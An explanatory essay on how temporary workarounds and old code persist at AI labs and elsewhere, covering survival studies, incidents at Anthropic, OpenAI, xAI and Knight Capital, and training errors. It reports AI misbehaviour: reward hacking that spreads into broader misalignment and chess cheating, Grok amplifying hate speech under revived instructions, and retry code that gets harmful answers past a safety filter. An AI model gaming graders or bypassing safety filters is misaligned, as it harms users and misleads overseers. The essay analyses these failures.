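The comparison with software is imperfect, because NASA's engineers formally reviewed the damage repeatedly, whereas a few lines of retry code may get no review after the first week. But the mistake in reasoning is the same. A run of successes is evidence only about the conditions the system has run under so far and the failures somebody would notice.

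Suppose the lab later adds a safety filter that replaces harmful answers with blank ones. The retry code cannot distinguish a blocked answer from a failed one, so it sends the request again, and occasionally the second answer gets past the filter. Users complain about blank answers, so six months without complaints show that the retry prevents them. Those months provide almost no evidence that the retry is safe, because hardly anyone will complain about getting an answer.

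### When removal stops being worthwhile

Some invented numbers show how sensible people can leave this workaround in place. Suppose that removing it takes 2 engineer-days when it is new, and 1 more day for every month that passes, as more code comes to depend on it. While it stays, it costs its team half a day a month in extra checking. If the team looks 12 months ahead, removing the workaround after $m$ months saves more time than it takes when

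$$2 + m < 0.5 \times 12 = 6$$

Removal therefore breaks even in month 4 and stops paying after that. In month 5, the team would spend 7 days to save 6.

This calculation leaves out people outside the team, such as users who might see a harmful answer and safety staff who think the filter caught it. If the risk to them counts as another day a month, removing the workaround saves 1.5 days a month, or 18 days over the year, and is worthwhile until month 16. From month 4 to month 16, the team has a good reason to keep the workaround even though removing it would be better overall. After month 16, keeping it is the right choice even with outsiders included, at least on these numbers and with a 12-month view.

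The team may well miss the early window too. Removing the workaround on the first day gains only 4 days over the year, so the team will put any feature worth more than that first, and each month of delay reduces the gain by a day. The result also depends heavily on how far ahead the team looks. If it cares only about a launch three months away, removal would save 1.5 days and take at least 2, so it is never worthwhile. If it looked three years ahead, removal would save 18 days and be worthwhile until month 16, even counting only the team's own time.

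AI coding agents could give teams more time to remove a workaround. If agents halved the work of removing it at every stage, the team with a 12-month view would have until month 10. They would not help with dependents that nobody knows about, since an agent has to find these before it can update them.

Managers also see the work and risk of removing a workaround much more clearly than the benefit. The removal appears in a schedule as several days of somebody's time, with some chance of breaking the billing system. The benefit is a few minutes saved here and there for different people, and users notice no change if the removal goes perfectly. An engineer who breaks something by removing old code will probably be blamed, but nobody is blamed for leaving it alone.

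In a real system, the work needed to remove the workaround might jump when a large product starts to depend on it, or level off once every team that needs it has connected, rather than rise by exactly a day a month. But the example does show that it matters whether new code can start depending on a workaround. If the team forbade this after month 3, removal would take 5 days for as long as the rule held, and would remain worthwhile.

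### How often developers remove their shortcuts

Research on admitted shortcuts is more encouraging than the invented example. Maldonado and colleagues found that developers removed most of them, after a median of about 18 to 172 days depending on the project. Later papers differ on these durations. *FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) lists 18.2 to 172.8 days as the averages and 82 to 613.2 days as the medians, but the original study's abstract confirms that the shorter figures are the medians, so the longer ones are presumably the means. Means that far above the medians suggest that developers removed most of the shortcuts fairly quickly but left a few in place for years.

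Muse and colleagues also report that the share of admitted shortcuts removed ranged from 40.5% to 90.6% across the five projects. In *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) took duplicates and inconsistencies out of the same data and counted 2,243 removals out of 3,727 admitted shortcuts, or 60%. The share still ranged from 31% in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, to 85% in Log4j, a logging tool.

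These studies count a shortcut as removed when its comment disappears, even if nobody repaired the code. Zampetti and colleagues examined 1,691 removed comments that had each been attached to a method, a named block of code. In 736 cases (44%), developers deleted the whole method or the larger class that contained it. In another 176 (10%), they deleted the comment and left the code as it was. In the remaining 779 (46%), they changed the code, though not always to repair the shortcut. Developers mentioned only about 8% of all removals in their commit messages, the notes they write when they save changes.

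In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) checked a random sample of the same removals by hand. They excluded comments that had not really disappeared or had never described a shortcut. In 58% of the remaining 286, the developers had not fixed the problem. If developers removed 60% of admitted shortcuts and fixed the problem in 42% of those cases, they deliberately repaired about a quarter of the total. This estimate is rough because the two teams cleaned the data differently.

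Some of the other three-quarters are gone because developers deleted the method that contained the shortcut, and a lab that throws away an old prototype clears its debt in the same way. The 10% of cases in which only the comment disappeared are more worrying. Some of those comments were out of date, and in other cases the developer had decided that the existing solution was good enough. But if the shortcut was a real problem, the code is as fragile as before, and the next engineer gets no warning.

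Developers rarely add tests even when they properly repair a shortcut. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* found that only 3.4% of commits that removed an admitted shortcut added a test aimed at it. This may matter less than it seems, since new bugs appeared in the affected code at nearly the same rate whether or not developers had changed the tests. However, the study covered only the short to medium term.

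Developers remove a fairly similar share of admitted shortcuts in several other kinds of software. According to *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026), an earlier study of 159 open-source projects put the share at about 57%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types*, found an average of 65.2% in seven deep-learning frameworks. These frameworks are useful evidence because large AI companies wrote some of them and use them in their own work. Developers had removed 56.8% of the admitted shortcuts in Google's TensorFlow and 70.4% of those in Facebook's (now Meta's) PyTorch. Liu and colleagues counted only shortcuts more than a year old, so that recent ones did not make the removal rate look too low.

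Developers of scientific software are less likely than other developers to remove the shortcuts they admit to, and they take longer when they do, with a median of more than 490 days in some projects. Part of an AI lab's code is scientific software, written by researchers to test ideas. Shortcuts probably last longer there than in the lab's consumer products, but no published study has measured this.

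### The first shortcut in a file

Selvanayagam and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They compared 159 open-source projects that use large language models, all started since November 2022, with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. They used a program to search the full history of each project for comments in which developers seemed to admit to a shortcut, and to record when each comment appeared and disappeared.

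A study like this has to deal with shortcuts that are still in the code when it ends. Leaving them out would make shortcuts seem shorter-lived than they are, because the ones left out include the oldest. The researchers used a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share that survives beyond time $t$ as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of shortcuts that developers remove at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still present and under observation just before. Suppose a study follows ten shortcuts, and developers remove two in the first month, so 80% survive. Two others then drop out because their projects started late and have no further history. If developers remove three of the remaining six in the second month, half of the 80% survive, which is 40%.

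| Type of project | Admitted shortcuts removed | First one in each file removed | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses large language models | 49.1% | 4.2% | 553 days |
| Older machine learning | 53.9% | 2.8% | 401 days |
| Ordinary software | 55.8% | 4.2% | 776 days |

Developers of the language-model projects removed about half of all admitted shortcuts, which fits the earlier studies. But they had removed the first shortcut in only 1,628 of the 38,417 files that contained any. Selvanayagam and colleagues think that developers regularly clean up recent, local shortcuts but build around the earliest ones until these become part of the structure. This would fit the invented example. The figure for ordinary software is the same, so the pattern isn't specific to language models.

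The 4.2% figure may be unreliable. If it counts the same comments as the 49.1% figure, developers removed about 82% of the shortcuts that were not first in their file. A difference that large between comments in the same files could partly come from how the study matched and counted them. The detection program was also unreliable: when the researchers checked 377 of its findings by hand, 44% were not admissions of technical debt. The survival figures depend on the program's labels, and developers have no reason to delete an ordinary comment that it mislabelled, so the true removal rates could be higher.

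Many of the language-model projects were also too young to show whether a shortcut is permanent. The researchers collected their data in early November 2025, when none of these projects had more than about three years of history. The reported median wait of 1,144 days before a file's first admitted shortcut appears impossible, because it is longer than the projects had existed. Their youth cannot be the main reason for the 4.2%, though, because the older projects had equally low figures. The study also included no code from inside a lab.

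The researchers also trained a model to predict which admitted shortcuts would last. For the language-model projects, it distinguished the quarter that survived longest from the quarter that developers removed fastest with 82% accuracy. The most useful predictors were the number of lines modified in the commit that introduced the shortcut and the size of the file. Large files often contain the code that serves a model to users, which the researchers suggest is hard to reorganise once it is running. Large files probably also have more code depending on them, but the prediction does not show that size causes shortcuts to last.

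### Shortcuts that wait for somebody else

Some temporary code has to stay until another organisation does something. Maipradit and colleagues call this "on-hold" debt, and it made up 5% of the comments they classified. In one example, a developer on Apache Camel, a tool for connecting business software, had copied code from another project, Spring. According to the comment, the copy could be removed once Spring's developers changed a method or fixed a particular bug. Such a comment is better than most because it includes the condition for removal. But nothing alerts the Camel team when that condition is met, so somebody has to remember to check.

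Selvanayagam and colleagues found the same situation in language-model software. They use the name Model-Stack Workaround Debt for code that compensates for missing or unreliable features in the tools around a model, such as the software that runs it. One developer wrote "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers need one to work out a prompt's length or cost in advance. The developer had to find a substitute and could not properly replace it until Anthropic released an official tokenizer.

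The researchers placed 6.3% of the comments they classified in this category, or about nine of 143. A related category, Model Dependency Debt, covers planned changes that must wait for an outside library, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated". It made up 11.2% of the comments by the main count, although other passages in the paper imply different shares for both categories. The examples show that these kinds of debt exist, but the sample is too small to estimate how common they are.

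Liu and colleagues have better data on how long such shortcuts last, drawn from seven frameworks. Developers removed 77.0% of admitted design shortcuts but only 48.1% of temporary fixes for immature outside software, the lowest rate of any type. The rate for these temporary fixes ranged from zero in one project to about three-quarters in another.

A lab can have this trouble too, even though it builds many of its own tools and can ask a colleague for a fix. It still depends on outside chips, cloud services and open-source libraries. Inside a large lab, the product team may have no more control over the serving team's priorities than an outside customer. If the serving team thinks the workaround has solved the problem, it has even less reason to provide a proper fix.

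### Whether old shortcuts get harder to remove

Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta (2021), in *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, studied problems nobody had admitted to. They used SonarQube, the same checking program He and colleagues used on the Cursor projects, and found 133,670 possible problems in the histories of 31 open-source systems and two company systems. Some were likely bugs or security weaknesses, but most were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain.

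In the open-source systems, between 92% and 99% of these problems survived their first 100 days, depending on the type. Security weaknesses were the most persistent. The problems that developers eventually removed had a median age of 398 days, but a quarter had lasted more than six years, and the oldest had lasted 18. Zabardast and colleagues concluded that problems that survive past 100 days tend to stay much longer.

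Old shortcuts may persist because developers remove the easy ones early, which is a simpler explanation than shortcuts becoming harder to remove with age. Suppose a project contains 50 trivial shortcuts, which developers remove within three months, and 50 awkward ones that nobody will ever touch. Every shortcut left after three months will then last for years, even though none has become harder to remove. Both effects probably occur in real projects. Separating them would require estimates of the work needed to remove the same shortcut at different ages, which none of these survival studies measured.

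Zabardast and colleagues also report that companies removed problems faster than open-source developers did, but this result depends entirely on one of the two companies, so it offers labs little reassurance. At that company, a communications business with more than a million lines of code, only 14% to 23% of problems remained after 100 days, and the median age at removal was 43 days. At the other, in banking and financial services, nearly all problems remained after 100 days, and the median age at removal was 580 days, longer than in the open-source systems.

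The difference probably has more to do with habits than with being a company. The first company's developers strongly emphasized clean code. The second company's team used SonarQube to keep new problems out but did not fix old ones. A lab could resemble either. OpenAI's team that built a product entirely with Codex tried to work like the first company, but no lab has published how long its shortcuts last.

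### OpenAI's main database

The best public example of a workaround becoming permanent at an AI lab is a database at OpenAI. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026), an engineering post by an OpenAI employee, describes how the company runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, behind ChatGPT and its service for outside developers. Nearly 50 servers hold copies of the data and answer read requests, but a single server, the primary, handles all writes (changes to the data).

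OpenAI can handle more reads by adding copies of the database, but this does not help with writes. PostgreSQL is also inefficient at writing, because it copies a whole row whenever a program changes one field in it. The usual solution is sharding, or dividing the data between several servers so that each handles the writes for its own part. Zhang explains that OpenAI has not done this because it would have to change hundreds of application endpoints, the places where its software handles particular kinds of request, which could take months or even years.

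The single primary was an ordinary design for a small product, and Zhang does not describe it as a temporary hack. ChatGPT's traffic then grew faster than anyone had experience handling. The case therefore shows how an early design choice becomes hard to change, and it applies to workarounds only by analogy. The mechanism is the same, however, because the hundreds of endpoints make the change difficult, as the billing code and the grading script do in the invented example.

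This design restricts what OpenAI's engineers can do and creates extra work for them. They may not add new tables to the database, so a feature that needs one must use a different, sharded system. They may make only light changes to existing tables, and the database cancels any that take more than five seconds. Filling in a new field for existing records can take over a week because OpenAI limits the speed to protect the primary. Engineers have also had to rewrite queries that put a heavy load on the database, including one that combined 12 tables and had caused several serious incidents.

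Those incidents often followed the same pattern. A sudden increase in load slowed the database, and requests began to time out. Programs then resent the failed requests, which increased the load further and could degrade all of ChatGPT. Code that resends failed requests can work well on ordinary days and still make an overload worse.

OpenAI has a strong defence of its decision. Zhang reports 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and fast responses even though the load on the database had grown more than tenfold in a year. The database had caused only one incident of the highest severity in the previous 12 months, when ChatGPT's new image generator attracted more than 100 million new users in a week and writes suddenly rose more than tenfold. Most of the load is reads, which the design handles well, and Zhang says there is ample room for growth. Spending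 years of engineering time to replace a system that works this well could easily be a mistake.

OpenAI's own figures measure what its users experience. They don't show how much time engineers lose to the restrictions, so an outsider cannot tell whether that is still less than the time sharding would take. The company may also have dealt with the easier part first, since it had already moved the write-heavy tasks that were simple to divide and was still working on the harder ones.

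The ban on new tables is probably the most useful lesson for other teams. It leaves the existing debt in place, but it sends new work to systems that OpenAI can expand, and so slows the growth in the effort needed to change the old one. The ban may not stop that growth completely, because engineers can presumably still write new endpoints that use the existing tables, and OpenAI would have to change each of these if it ever sharded the database.

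## What happens when old or temporary code is removed or runs again?

Removing temporary code can expose a fault that the code was hiding. Leaving it in place is also risky, because a later change can make it run again in a system that is now very different. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround, and some of its models began to give worse answers. A month earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic comments after an update brought back old instructions. The best-documented case of obsolete code running again did not involve AI. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million that way in 2012.

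### How Claude picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving stack picks one at random, favoring more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the system should always pick the most probable token.

To avoid nonsense, Anthropic excludes very improbable tokens with top-p sampling, which keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the tokens, which is awkward because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more. An operation called top-k helps by finding the most probable tokens. On TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, Anthropic used an approximate top-k because it was much faster. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes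 only among the least probable tokens, where they would hardly matter.

A mistake about the most probable token matters much more. In this invented example, a user has asked about the solar system and the model has written "The largest planet is".

| Next token | Normal probability | Probability if "Jupiter" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 94% | 0% |
| Saturn | 3% | 50% |
| the | 2% | 33% |
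| Earth | 1% | 17% |

The model still gives "Jupiter" a much higher score than the other tokens, but the serving stack drops it, so the other three tokens share all the probability. At temperature zero, the user now always gets "Saturn". At a higher temperature, the answer varies. A third of the time the next token is "the", after which the model may still answer correctly with "the gas giant Jupiter".

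### A workaround that hid two faults

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They deployed a workaround for that case.

The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, can convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Some steps therefore ran at 16 bits and others at 32, and they could rank different tokens as the most probable.

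Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4021 and 0.4018. A step that keeps four decimal places puts the first token ahead. A step that keeps only two rounds both to 0.40 and may pick the second. If the program relies on both steps picking the same token, it can discard the one it should have kept. The real formats use binary digits, but the problem is the same.

By August 11, 2025, the engineers had traced the dropped token to this mismatch. The XLA compiler was working as intended. Later that month, they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

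They were right about the precision problem, but the approximate top-k operation had a separate fault. A bug in XLA sometimes made it return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token. The workaround had accidentally hidden this fault.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Engineers add the workaround |
| August 11, 2025 | A code change records the cause of the precision problem |
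| August 25 or 26 | The rewrite goes live without the workaround |
| September 4 | Anthropic reverses the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic reverses it for Claude Opus 3 |

Anthropic gives both August dates in its postmortem. It confirmed the top-k fault only in Haiku 3.5, whose users had the faulty code for about ten days. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

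The removal does not seem careless. The engineers had found a root cause, fixed it and then removed the workaround, as guides to technical debt would advise. Their mistake was to assume that the workaround did only what they had written it to do. Keeping it would have protected users for longer, but the top-k fault would have stayed hidden.

Comparing the new code's output with and without the workaround might have revealed the problem before release, but a quick comparison could easily have missed it. The fault appeared only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on.

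### The approximation was no longer necessary

While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-k no longer slowed the system as much as it once had. They switched to it, moved more operations to 32-bit precision, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with the XLA team on a fix for the compiler.

Anthropic does not say when exact top-k became fast enough to use. If that happened before August, the company could have removed the risk earlier with little loss of speed. The original decision was reasonable when the exact version was slow, but nothing alerted anyone when that changed. The developers who wait for another project to fix a bug have the same problem. In technical debt terms, the principal had fallen, and the engineers found out only because they measured it again after an incident.

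The repair, a switch to exact top-k, can also slightly change which tokens are included near the top-p threshold, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p settings. Those customers had presumably chosen settings that suited the approximation. This is a mild form of the correction cascade, in which fixing one part of a system upsets adjustments that other people have made to suit it.

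### Why Anthropic was slow to find the fault

Two unrelated faults were also degrading Claude's answers at the time. One, which began on August 5, sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. The other was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic has not published how many requests the top-k fault affected. That fault cannot have caused the first complaints, in early August, because the workaround was still in place.

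Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints looked like a random decline. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more requests to the wrong servers. The engineers did not immediately connect the rise in complaints to that change.

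Anthropic's tests also missed the problem. Before a release, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and tries the change on a small group first. It later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small decline is hard to notice. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and takes a test of 500 new questions. The typical chance variation in its score is

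$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. One run of this test could not reliably detect a fault that lowers the score by one point. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, as in the example where "the" still leads to "Jupiter", and then the fault may not lower the score at all.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but the engineers needed examples of bad answers to reproduce the faults. Anthropic kept the limits and said it would build better tools for investigating the feedback users submit.

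The programmer Mike Hearn thought that Anthropic's plans relied too heavily on evaluations. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he pointed out an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The code Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to read them. Hearn was judging from a few published snippets, but his criticism seems fair because a program can check directly whether the most probable token is kept during sampling, and the result is much less noisy than a score on hundreds of questions.

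Unit tests would not catch everything, though. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026 that unit tests, end-to-end tests and several code reviews missed. The bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had hidden it in most command-line sessions. Temporary code was not involved, but one piece of code was again masking a fault in another.

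Anthropic reported only quality problems from the top-k fault. In principle, the fault could also have affected safety. If a model gives 97% probability to a word that begins a refusal and the serving stack drops that word, the answer will begin with a different word, and the model may continue from it instead of refusing. Nothing published suggests that this happened.

### Lifting a temporary pause at OpenAI

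A temporary protection can also cause trouble when it ends. OpenAI (2026) reported that on March 4, 2026, many requests to its models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes. A circuit breaker, software that halts certain operations to prevent damage, had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the circuit breaker released, all of these changes ran at once and disabled several of the programs that run the models.

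The queued commands, rather than the code, were obsolete, and the incident affected only reliability. But it resembles Anthropic's case because other parts of the system kept running normally while a temporary measure was in place, and the consequences appeared only when the measure ended. OpenAI said it would add safeguards to stop queued changes from running in large batches after a long pause.

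Old faults can surface even when nobody removes any code. In *Core dump epidemiology*, Bronson (2026) traced crashes in OpenAI's data systems to an 18-year-old bug in a widely used open-source library. The crashes began after OpenAI's engineers made a small change to other code, and became frequent only when the load increased.

### How Knight Capital's old code ran again

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, suffered a loss in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using nine years before the loss.

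Power Peg was part of a program that took a customer's order, split it into smaller orders and sent these to the market. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. The failure then developed in stages:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
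3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on-off switch) that had once activated it.
4. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed.
5. On August 1, orders with the flag switched on reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

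Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time. It should have stopped after ten purchases, but without a working counter it kept buying. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm ended up with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag switched on, so more orders activated it. Returning to older code helped in Anthropic's case, presumably because that code still contained the workaround.

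Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened that morning, each mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster drill. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could also send out wrong orders. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

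The harm was financial, and some of it fell on other investors, who got worse prices because of Knight's trades. The case is useful for thinking about AI labs because a regulator with legal powers reconstructed it in detail, whereas the public has mostly the companies' own accounts of the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

### Grok's old instructions

Grok's July 2025 failure is the clearest case of obsolete material causing a safety problem at an AI lab. Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies to users who mention it in a post. That month it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as described by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

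xAI published an explanation a few days later, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated some code upstream of the Grok bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

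xAI then ran experiments to find out which of the old lines had done the damage. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the results. Three lines were mainly responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok sometimes put engaging the user ahead of its core values. It also reinforced hate speech already present in a thread, when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

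The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek, writing before xAI published its explanation, thought that Grok's instructions, training and source material had probably all contributed. xAI did not mention the weekend change in its explanation, and outsiders cannot repeat its experiments to see how much difference that change made. A few days later, xAI also reported a separate fault in its Grok 4 model, unrelated to old code. Willison (2025) noted that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

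xAI already had some protection against bad instructions. After the incident in May, it had promised to review every change to Grok's prompt. But the July update was a change to code, so a rule about prompts may not have covered it. xAI also described testing each new model by itself and then again as part of the bot, but did not say whether the July update went through those tests. Afterwards it deleted the old instructions, reworked the system, and simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

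xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, since no other service that used the model was affected. This is good evidence that the update set off the failure. But the model still followed the old instructions when it should have refused. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A model with a stronger tendency to refuse would probably have done less harm with the same instructions.

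## Why can a training mistake outlast the code that caused it?

xAI could stop Grok from following its old instructions by deleting them, because a model reads its prompt afresh for each answer. Mistakes in training are harder to undo. Training changes the model itself, and deleting the faulty code afterwards does not change the model back. A bad habit can also reach the next model if the lab reuses the first one's answers as training data. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' fondness for goblins to a mistake of this kind. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed errors that matter more for safety, in which the training process accidentally took account of what models wrote in their reasoning.

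### What a deleted reward leaves behind

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is a program, often another language model. In simplified form, the weights after $T$ steps are

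$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \, g_t$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $r_t$ is the score at step $t$, $g_t$ is the change that would make that attempt more likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

Suppose a grader starts giving wrong scores at step 1,000 and engineers repair it at step 2,000. Later scores will be correct, but the model's weights still include a thousand faulty updates. The engineers can't undo the fault by subtracting those updates, because everything the model tried after step 1,000 depended on weights that the fault had already altered. To remove the effect entirely, they would have to go back to a copy of the model from before step 1,000 and repeat the rest of the training. Later training may happen to weaken a habit the model learned from the wrong scores, but the engineers can't count on this unless some of that training favours answers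 without the habit.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Labs sometimes take these examples from an earlier model, which can pass that model's habits to the new one. Suppose a faulty reward raises a model's use of a stock phrase from 2% of answers to 6%. If the lab fine-tunes its next model on those answers, that model may start at about 6% even if it is never trained with the faulty reward. If the reward is still in place and triples the rate again, the second model ends up at 18%.

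The examples used to fine-tune a model may matter a good deal for safety. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on Gemini's usual examples. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and this fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warned against assuming the same of other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

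### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

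Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and this time found them concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt called for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as other responses. If the mentions had come from a wider internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

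The prompt explained part of this, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words, and one reward signal stood out. OpenAI had designed this reward to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the audited datasets it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", which nobody had intended.

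OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. As an invented example, if the share of Nerdy answers containing them rose from 3% to 9%, the share of other answers containing them would rise from 0.1% to nearly 0.3%. This can happen because the model uses the same weights with or without the prompt.

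OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then made the habit stronger:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes readier still to use the word.

There is less evidence for the last two steps than for the others. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. But OpenAI did not report training a model without those examples to see whether it would stop mentioning goblins.

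OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers dropped. The model had not changed, but it no longer received the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers left out. OpenAI's account does not settle whether GPT-5.5 got the habit from old answers, the old reward or both.

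Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, which appears twice, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Gizmodo found it in a file that OpenAI had made public and reported it in *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, but without OpenAI's explanation could not work out why it mattered so much. An engineer who finds the instruction in two years might be just as puzzled.

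OpenAI has since explained the instruction publicly and published a command that lets users run Codex without it. But its report gives no condition for removing the instruction. A sensible condition would be that a model trained on the cleaned data passes a test that counts mentions of goblins in its output with the instruction switched off.

During training, a model can learn to get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This habit can spread. Anthropic showed in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks in its real training environments then misbehaved in unrelated ways, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result with two other models,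 GPT-OSS and Kimi. They went on to cheat in a test involving the chess program Stockfish, but often missed obvious shortcuts elsewhere and showed basically no misbehaviour beyond the cheating. How far a bad habit spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and how its developers train it.

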